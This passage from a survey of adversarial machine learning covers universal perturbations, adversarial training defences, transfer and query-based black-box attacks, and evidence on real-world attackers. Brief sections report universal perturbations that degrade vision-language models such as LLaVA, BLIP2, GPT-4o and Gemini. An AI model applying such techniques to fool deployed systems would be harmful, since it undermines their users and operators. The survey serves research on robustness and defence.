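Scionis and colleagues didn't include the Carlini-Wagner attack among the candidates, and AutoAttack doesn't contain it either. But ALMA and PDGD use a similar penalty for images that keep their label, and they adjust its weight during a single run, which avoids the slow search for c. DDN was a candidate, but the program didn't select it for L2 despite its top score in AttackBench. An attack that is excellent alone can add little to a group if the others already find equally small changes on the same images.

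Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at a range of budgets and found that the ranking of the defended models changed with the budget. In L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. They recommend reporting accuracy over the whole range. Their own attack groups contain only gradient-based attacks, so a defence that masks its gradients could look more robust than it is. AutoAttack partly reduces this risk by including Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

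## Newer universal attacks and models trained to resist them

The original universal algorithm runs DeepFool on one image at a time. Later methods mostly drop DeepFool and fool the same networks more often, within the same L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues treat the perturbation v as something to train, much like a network's weights. They look for the v that solves

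maximise (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + v)

such that ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the model's training loss, N is the number of sample images and ε is the size limit. Each step takes a batch of images, moves v in a direction that raises their average loss, and brings v back within the limit if necessary.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation raises the loss to 100 on one image out of ten and leaves it at 0.1 on the other nine, which keep their labels. The average loss is about 10.1. Another perturbation changes the labels of all ten images by raising the loss on each to 2, but the average is only 2. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss for each image. With a cap of 9, the averages become 0.99 and 2, so maximizing the average favors the second perturbation. On Inception v3, the attack worked better with this cap than without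 one.

The new attack and a rerun of the original algorithm used the same 5,000 images and 10 passes. On VGG-16, the new attack reduced accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 36.0% for the original, and was about 6 times as fast. On Inception v1 (GoogLeNet), it reduced accuracy to 19.8%, compared with 40.7% for the original, and was about 20 times as fast.

### Generator networks and attacks without training images

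Another approach is to train a second network to produce perturbations. The 2021 survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues describes two examples. Generative adversarial perturbations (GAP) turns a random pattern into a perturbation and scales it to the size limit. NAG (network for adversary generation) uses a loss that rewards the generator for lowering the target model's confidence in its original labels and for producing perturbations that differ from one another. The target model's weights stay fixed. NAG's published fooling rates are 77.6% on VGG-16 and 87.2% on ResNet-152. An attacker who needs only one perturbation gains little from the variety and still has to train a generator.

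Data-free methods create universal perturbations without using training images. Fast Feature Fool searches for a perturbation that makes the neurons in every layer respond as strongly as possible, which is meant to mask the features of any real image. It fooled VGG-16 on only 47.1% of images. Its extension, GD-UAP, reached 63.1% on VGG-16 but 37.3% on ResNet-152.

The survey also lists some much higher rates as data-free, including 92.2% on VGG-16, but the attack behind that figure used photographs from COCO, another image collection, in place of the model's training images. Data-free attacks have improved since then, at least on the networks that are easiest to fool. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports a fooling rate of 96.7% on AlexNet for AT-UAP-U, an earlier data-free attack, compared with 80.9% for Fast Feature Fool.

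### Six methods under one protocol

In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran six methods on the same five networks with a perturbation limit of 10/255. They measured fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives their white-box results for two of the networks.

| Method | VGG-16, 10,000 images | VGG-16, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images |
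|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 75.4% | 26.7% | 57.4% | 18.0% |
| GAP (generator) | 84.6% | 57.8% | 73.8% | 46.7% |
| SPGD (batch gradient ascent) | 92.8% | 73.1% | 90.3% | 18.9% |
| AT-UAP | 96.7% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| SGA | 97.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 43.0% |
| DM-UAP | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

SPGD is the method of Shafahi and colleagues, and AT-UAP, SGA and DM-UAP build on it. AT-UAP first alters each sample image slightly to make the model more confident in its label, which makes the label harder for v to change. SGA combines the gradients from many small batches into a steadier estimate. DM-UAP, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, adjusts both the network's weights and the images to make the original labels harder to change, then updates v using the adjusted weights and images. It allows larger adjustments as training goes on.

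With 10,000 images, most of the improvement comes from replacing DeepFool with batch gradients. This adds 17 percentage points on VGG-16 and 33 on ResNet-152, while the later refinements together add at most 6. With 500 images, the refinements seem to matter far more, since SPGD hardly beats the original algorithm on ResNet-152.

But the number of updates may explain part of that result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used batches of 125 and 20 passes through the images. If SPGD followed these settings, it made 1,600 updates with 10,000 images and only 80 with 500. Shafahi and colleagues had increased the passes to 100 when they used 500 images. SPGD was also faster on VGG-16, where it took 28 minutes and DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes.

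### What goes wrong when papers copy figures

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also include a table of white-box fooling rates taken mostly from other papers. In that table, the original algorithm fools ResNet-152 on 84.0% of images, compared with 57.4% in their own run, and GoogLeNet on 78.9%, compared with 55.0%. The lower GoogLeNet figure is probably more typical of the published code, because the rerun by Shafahi and colleagues also implied a rate of at most about 60%.

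Copying introduces other errors:

- **Network names.** The 2021 survey lists the original algorithm's 93.3% under AlexNet, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it on CaffeNet. GAP's 82.7% appears under GoogLeNet in the survey and under Inception v3 in an earlier paper with the same first two authors.
- **Averages.** In the copied table, GAP has a slightly lower average than the original algorithm (82.2% against 82.5%), although it did better on every network for which both have a figure. GAP's average covers three networks and the original's covers five, including CaffeNet's high rate.
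- **Accuracy and fooling rate.** The 22.5% accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues measured on VGG-16 implies a fooling rate of at most about 78%, unless many wrong labels became correct. The later run of the same method reached 92.8%. The choice of measure can't explain this gap, but twice as many images and passes might.
- **Weights and preprocessing.** VGG-16 classified 70.9% of unmodified images correctly in one paper and about 71.6% in another, and ResNet-152 varied from 76.8% to 78.3%. Networks with the same name therefore had different weights or received differently prepared images.

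A difference of one or two points between copied figures therefore doesn't justify a ranking. Batch gradients have a much larger advantage over the original algorithm, and it appears in both direct comparisons.

### Why fine-tuning barely helped

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make VGG-F resistant by training it further on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations and gave each training image a 50% chance of receiving one of them, scaled to the smallest size that would fool the model on that image. After five extra passes through the training set, they computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% for the one computed before retraining.

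They then computed ten more perturbations against the retrained network and repeated the procedure. The fooling rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never got it below 76.2%.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the model overfits to a fixed set of ten perturbations. It learns to ignore those ten, but the attacker can compute another. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) treats training as a game between model and attacker, and keeps adding new perturbations to the set as the model changes. In the tests by Mummadi and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training against per-image attacks worked better than either defence.

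### Training against a perturbation that keeps changing

Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues propose, updates the perturbation throughout training. It looks for the network weights w that solve

min over w of max over ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε of (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + v)

The inner maximum is the universal attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Adversarial training against per-image attacks puts the maximum inside the sum instead, so every image gets its own worst perturbation:

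min over w of (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖vᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ℓ(w, xᵢ + vᵢ)

Solving the inner problem from scratch for every batch would take far too long, so Shafahi and colleagues keep a single v throughout training and update it once per batch, just after the weights. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A faster version computes both updates from the same backward pass and adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

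Mummadi and colleagues question whether such a gradually changing perturbation can keep up with the model's weights during training. Shafahi and colleagues' results suggest that it can, because they tested each finished model with newly computed perturbations. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 10, the attack reduced an ordinary AlexNet's accuracy from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal training, accuracy was 49.5% on unmodified images and 42.0% under attack. With the version of training that needs less computation, accuracy under attack was 28.3%. A ResNet-101's accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%.

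### Universal attacks on robust models

On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues also attacked models trained to resist per-image attacks. The table gives accuracy with an L-infinity limit of 8.

| Training | Unmodified images | Universal attack | Per-image attack (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, fast gradient sign | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
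| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

The universal attack is almost as damaging as the per-image one against the ordinary model. Against the PGD-trained model, it lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while the per-image attack lowers it by more than 41. Shafahi and colleagues don't give fooling rates, but the two accuracies imply that the universal attack's rate against the PGD-trained model is between 1% and 27%. A per-image attack can always do at least as well as a universal one at the same budget, but that alone doesn't imply a gap this large.

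PGD training is a wasteful defence if universal attacks are the only concern. It took about four times as much computation as universal training and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 8 points, compared with less than 2 for universal training. However, universal training gives limited protection against per-image attacks.

The same comparison isn't available for ImageNet at size 10, the usual limit for universal perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues report that no ImageNet model could withstand untargeted per-image perturbations of that size, so per-image defences for ImageNet used smaller limits.

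Mummadi and colleagues propose a compromise between ordinary adversarial training and training against universal perturbations. They split each batch into groups and compute one perturbation per group, so with 128 images in groups of 64, the model trains against two perturbations instead of 128. Groups of one image give ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups come closer to training against a universal perturbation. The method takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training.

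Robustness here is the size of the smallest universal perturbation found that caused an error rate of 75%. Each size is an upper bound, since a smaller perturbation might have the same effect. On CIFAR-10, the size rose from 14.9 to 22.7 without any loss of accuracy on unmodified images, and to 44.1 for a model with 90% accuracy. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 8.4 to 25.6, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

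One test measured how large per-image and universal perturbations must be to fool a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker's goal was to make the network label the image as one particular other scene. Against an adversarially trained network, per-image perturbations of size 11 were enough, while universal ones needed a size of 62.5. With shared perturbations in training, the sizes were 5.9 and 111.7, so the network was more robust to universal attacks but less robust to per-image ones.

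Mummadi and colleagues explain this by what each attack can do to an image. A per-image perturbation can add patterns from the target scene and also weaken existing edges. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it can't be matched to the positions of the edges in each one and has to add stronger patterns instead. Training with shared perturbations mainly makes the network resistant to added patterns. This supports the view that universal perturbations work as features, at least for targeted attacks.

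Defences that clean the image before classifying it have been tested less rigorously. In the 2025 comparison, DM-UAP's average fooling rate was 80.1% after JPEG compression and 39.7% after DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. Two other attacks both averaged 37.8% against DiffPure, and such similar rates may mean that DiffPure itself changes many predicted labels. The attacks also don't appear to have been adapted to the defences, so an adaptive attack could do better.

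### When the attacker wants to fool only some classes

A perturbation that makes a model fail on everything is easy to notice. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes perturbations meant to change the labels of a few chosen classes and leave the rest alone. It minimises an untargeted form of the Carlini-Wagner margin loss for images from the chosen classes, and uses cross-entropy to preserve the label for all other images. Half of each batch comes from the chosen classes.

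The score is the drop in accuracy on the chosen classes minus the drop on the others, so an attack with a high overall fooling rate can score poorly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a perturbation computed only from five chosen classes cut accuracy by 63.2 points on those classes and 53.7 on the rest, for a score of 9.5. The selective version cut accuracy by 48.8 points on the chosen classes but only 17.3 on the rest, for a score of 31.5.

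The results also depend on the classes. On ImageNet, with a larger limit of 15, a perturbation aimed at three aircraft classes lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 78.7 points on those classes and 16.1 on the others. One aimed at three classes of space objects lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 20.0 points on those classes and 18.5 on the others, so it was hardly selective.

### Vision transformers

The five networks in the 2025 comparison are all convolutional and had appeared by 2016. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which use self-attention instead of convolutions to combine information from different parts of an image. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that recent studies have found that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations against vision transformers.

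Zhang, Xu and colleagues computed universal perturbations on four transformers but report only how well these fooled convolutional networks. DM-UAP's 98.4% fooling rate on VGG-16, a convolutional network, is therefore poor evidence of how vulnerable a transformer would be, even to an attacker with full access to it.

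## What remains without full access to the model

An attacker who can't compute the target model's gradients can attack a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope the result transfers to the target. If the target answers queries, the attacker can also learn from its outputs how to change the image.

### Why the smallest change transfers badly

With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an image that only just crosses the surrogate model's decision boundary. Another model trained for the same task has a similar but not identical boundary, and a small difference is enough to make the attack fail on that model.

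In the earlier linear example, a change of 2.5 was just enough to close a logit gap of 5. Suppose the target model has a gap of 5.5 on the same image. Its gradient points in a slightly different direction, so each unit of the surrogate's best change reduces the gap by only 1.5. A change of 2.5 then reduces the gap by 3.75, and the label stays the same. With κ = 3, the attack makes a change of 4, which is enough to overcome a gap of 6, so the example transfers.

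However, a larger change can't make up for a bad direction. If each unit of change closed the target's gap by only 0.5, the attacker would need a change of 11.

Carlini and Wagner tested how κ, the lead the chosen label must have over the others, affects transfer between two digit classifiers. They trained each classifier on a different half of the MNIST training images, made adversarial examples on one and ran them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly from κ = 0 to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the target was a distilled network, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. This gives an attacker a second way to break distillation, without computing any gradients of the distilled network.

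A κ of 20 requires the attack to make the model far more confident than it is on a typical image. On Carlini and Wagner's ordinary network, the absolute values of all the logits for an image added up to 5.8 on average, and the gap between two logits can't exceed that sum. They report the transfer rates but not how large the changes to the images were. Their test was also an easy case for transfer, because both models were digit classifiers of the same design.

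### Gradient-sign attacks transfer better on ImageNet

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran a much harder test. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs on each of 18 networks and tried them on the other 17, which gave 306 pairs. For untargeted attacks, the order from best to worst transfer was:

1. fast gradient sign
2. iterated gradient sign
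3. EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the L1 size of the change
4. Carlini-Wagner

The white-box results were nearly the reverse. Targeted fast gradient sign succeeded less than 3% of the time on the model it was computed for, while the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 almost always succeeded on nearly all the models.

Su and colleagues found that raising κ improved the Carlini-Wagner attack's transfer only slightly, unlike on MNIST. One reason is probably that many of their 18 networks have very different designs. Another is that the same κ is harder to reach on some networks than on others, because their logits cover different ranges. On one small network, κ = 40 reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, although that network was among the easiest to fool. The transfer rate also included examples that had failed on the surrogate, so setting κ too high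 can lower the measured rate.

The ranking compares attacks that change the image by different amounts. Su and colleagues let iterated gradient sign change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and its transfer improved as they raised the limit from 0.1 to 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searched for the smallest L2 change. Size doesn't fully explain the ranking, because iterated gradient sign also transferred better with fewer steps. The extra steps apparently fit the change more closely to the surrogate.

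Transfer also depended on the choice of surrogate. Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to all the other networks, while most examples from other networks transferred only within their own family. Transfer could also be one-sided, as VGG-16 examples often fooled Inception-v2 but Inception-v2 examples were much less effective against VGG. Targeted attacks transferred far less than untargeted ones, even though Su and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful whenever the chosen label was among the target model's top five.

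### One universal perturbation on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed an L-infinity perturbation for each of six networks and tested it on the other five. Each row of the table is the network used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network it was tested on. The last column is the mean over the five other networks, calculated here from the paper's figures.

| Computed on | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Mean on others |
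|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 84.0% | 47.1% |

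The VGG-19 perturbation fooled every other network on more than 53% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled them on only 39% to 46%. The two deep VGG networks were the best surrogates, as they were for per-image attacks. Su and colleagues suggest this is because later networks build on VGG's simple convolutional design.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adding the VGG-19 perturbation to a new image is likely to fool an unknown network. That is reasonable for networks like these six, but it depends on the attacker choosing a good surrogate. A perturbation computed on GoogLeNet would have failed more than half the time on every other network. We can't tell from these figures whether universal perturbations transfer better than Carlini-Wagner examples of the same size, because neither study tested both.

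### Vision-language encoders

Many newer systems process images with a version of CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. To classify an image, CLIP picks the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's. Dozens of CLIP encoders are publicly available, so an attacker can choose from many surrogates.

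Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, use surrogate encoders to compute a universal perturbation v that makes the embedding of x + v as different as possible from the embedding of the image x, on average over many images and several encoders. Each step uses some of the surrogates, favouring those that v has fooled least so far. The L-infinity limit is 12/255, slightly above the usual 10/255 for universal perturbations.

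The result was tested on nine encoders that weren't among the surrogates. The success rate here is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys, so a fall from 70% to 28% counts as 60%.

| Surrogates | Mean over eight datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier method averaged 51.6%, only slightly more than their own attack with a single surrogate. They attribute their attack's success mainly to the measure it uses to favour hard-to-fool surrogates. But with 16 surrogates, choosing at random still gave 66.9%, and going from one surrogate to 16 added about 21 percentage points. The variety of surrogates therefore seems to matter much more than how the attack chooses among them. The surrogates' design also matters, because perturbations made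 on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, while those made on transformers could also fool convolutional encoders.

The same perturbation had very uneven effects on four models that describe images or answer questions about them. With 64 surrogates, it lowered BLIP2's captioning score on one standard dataset by 64.1% and LLaVA's by 29.6%. On a set of questions about photographs, MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4.0%.

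*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) also finds partial transfer between detectors of AI-generated images built on different image encoders, including CLIP, Swin and DINOv2. Attacks transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time. Perturbations made on DINOv2 succeeded in 31% of attempts against CLIP and 28% against Swin, and DINOv2 was hard to fool with perturbations made on the other encoders.

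*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) addresses a harder task, in which one perturbation must steer any image towards a chosen target on commercial models. It reports gains of 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0, both older models by then, over the strongest earlier universal method. These gains don't show how often the attack succeeds, but they suggest that universal perturbations can work on closed models.

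### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the target model returns a probability for every class, an attacker can estimate its gradient from queries. The attacker queries the model once with a pixel value slightly above its original value and once with it the same amount below. If the logit gap is 0.98 with the pixel 0.01 higher and 1.04 with it 0.01 lower, the estimated slope for that pixel is (0.98 − 1.04)/0.02 = −3.

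ZOO, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, uses such estimates to run the Carlini-Wagner attack without access to the model's parameters. The margin loss needs logits, but logarithms of the probabilities work just as well. Softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, and that sum cancels out when one logarithm is subtracted from another:

log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ = Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ

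Here F(x)ᵢ is the probability of class i and Z(x)ᵢ its logit. For the earlier cat image, log 0.66 − log 0.24 is about 1.0, which is the gap between the cat and dog logits. An attacker who sees precise probabilities can therefore compute the same loss as one with full access, unless the computer has rounded some of them to zero.

The problem is the number of queries. A full gradient takes two for every pixel value:

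| Image | Pixel values | Queries per gradient | Queries for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1,568 | 1.6 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 6.1 million |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 268,203 | 536,406 | 536 million |

ZOO uses fewer queries per step by updating only a small batch of pixel values at a time. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, reports that later methods mostly look for better random directions instead. They change many pixels together and measure the slope along that direction, so one estimate needs far fewer queries than a full gradient but is less precise.

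Some models return only a label, so for most images the attacker has no slope to measure. Attacks on these models usually start from an image that already has the label the attacker wants, then move it closer to the original image while keeping that label.

Real services may limit the number of queries, charge for them or treat many similar images as suspicious. With a universal perturbation, the attacker needs queries only while computing it and can then apply it to many images. For example, a million queries would average 20 per image over 50,000 images. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes an attack that uses only queries to compute a universal image perturbation together with a change to the text prompt.

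### How rankings change with access

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much information each query returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Even with the same access, the best approach depends on the goal. Attacks that estimate gradients are better at finding small changes, while attacks that search without gradients tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially in L-infinity.

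Attacks designed for one kind of access can do surprisingly badly with another. Suya and colleagues adapted an existing attack to models that return scores for only their top few classes. It got the best results so far for that setting, but still did worse than attacks that use only the label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so having them can't make the task harder. The result must therefore reflect how little work researchers had put into that setting.

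In another test, they gave an attack that had lost to a newer method surrogate models to use alongside its queries. This overturned the newer paper's claim that its method was better. They also object to comparing transfer attacks at an equal number of steps, because a real attacker has limited time, and some attacks can run more steps in that time and reach higher success rates.

The term "black-box" covers different kinds of access. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, quote one paper in which the black-box attacker has no data for training a surrogate and another in which the attacker starts with pre-trained models for the same task. A success rate measured in the second setting is weak evidence of how well an attack would work in the first.

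### Rounding, compression and cameras

An image often changes between the attacker's computer and the model. Saving it rounds the pixel values, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a camera adds blur and noise and changes the lighting and angle. These changes can easily push an adversarial example that barely crosses the model's decision boundary back to the correct side.

In the linear example, suppose processing weakens the attacker's change by 20%. The smallest successful change shrinks from 2.5 to 2, which leaves a gap of 1, so the attack fails. With κ = 3, the change shrinks from 4 to 3.2, which is still more than the 2.5 needed, so the attack succeeds.

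The blurring defence described earlier undid most Carlini-Wagner examples until the attack took the blur into account. Su and colleagues found that resizing images significantly reduced transfer, so they instead cropped them or added a white border to fit each network's input size.

Larger perturbations can lose more of their strength and still work. For example, the universal attack DM-UAP still fooled networks on most images after JPEG compression, whereas rounding pixel values can be enough to undo a minimal Carlini-Wagner change. This contrast reflects the size of the perturbations rather than the methods, since a Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ also makes larger changes.

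To prepare for a camera, an attacker can average the loss over many simulated versions of the image:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · average over T of f(T(x + δ))

where T is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a blur, a rotation or a change in brightness. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea against defences that randomly transform the image. Averaging makes the attack more dependable across viewing conditions, but it usually requires a larger change. It also takes more computation, since an average over 30 versions needs 30 gradients per step.

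Physical attacks are possible. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial images still fooled a model after being photographed. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which an object-recognition system mistook a subtly altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Neither result shows that a minimal Carlini-Wagner change, or a universal perturbation made for digital images, would still work in the physical world.

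### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by any attack that used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which went to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found low-effort tricks that attackers have used for decades.

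Deployed systems also give attackers less access and feedback than a typical experiment does. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so an attacker can't easily tell which change made a difference. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice they are parts of larger systems.

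Query counts also don't measure the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm.

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence that no one uses gradients, because a successful adversarial example may leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for research into recognising adversarial examples after an attack. Attackers may also have fewer simple tricks to fall back on in image recognition than in phishing and spam.

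Later work has added little new evidence of real incidents:

- *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some turn out to be demonstrations by academics, and it isn't clear who would want to carry out such attacks for real.
- *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers might use fuzzing, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work.
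- *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network-intrusion detector. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

An attacker can also use perturbations that someone else has already computed from a model's gradients. Huang and colleagues have published a collection of universal perturbations for CLIP encoders.
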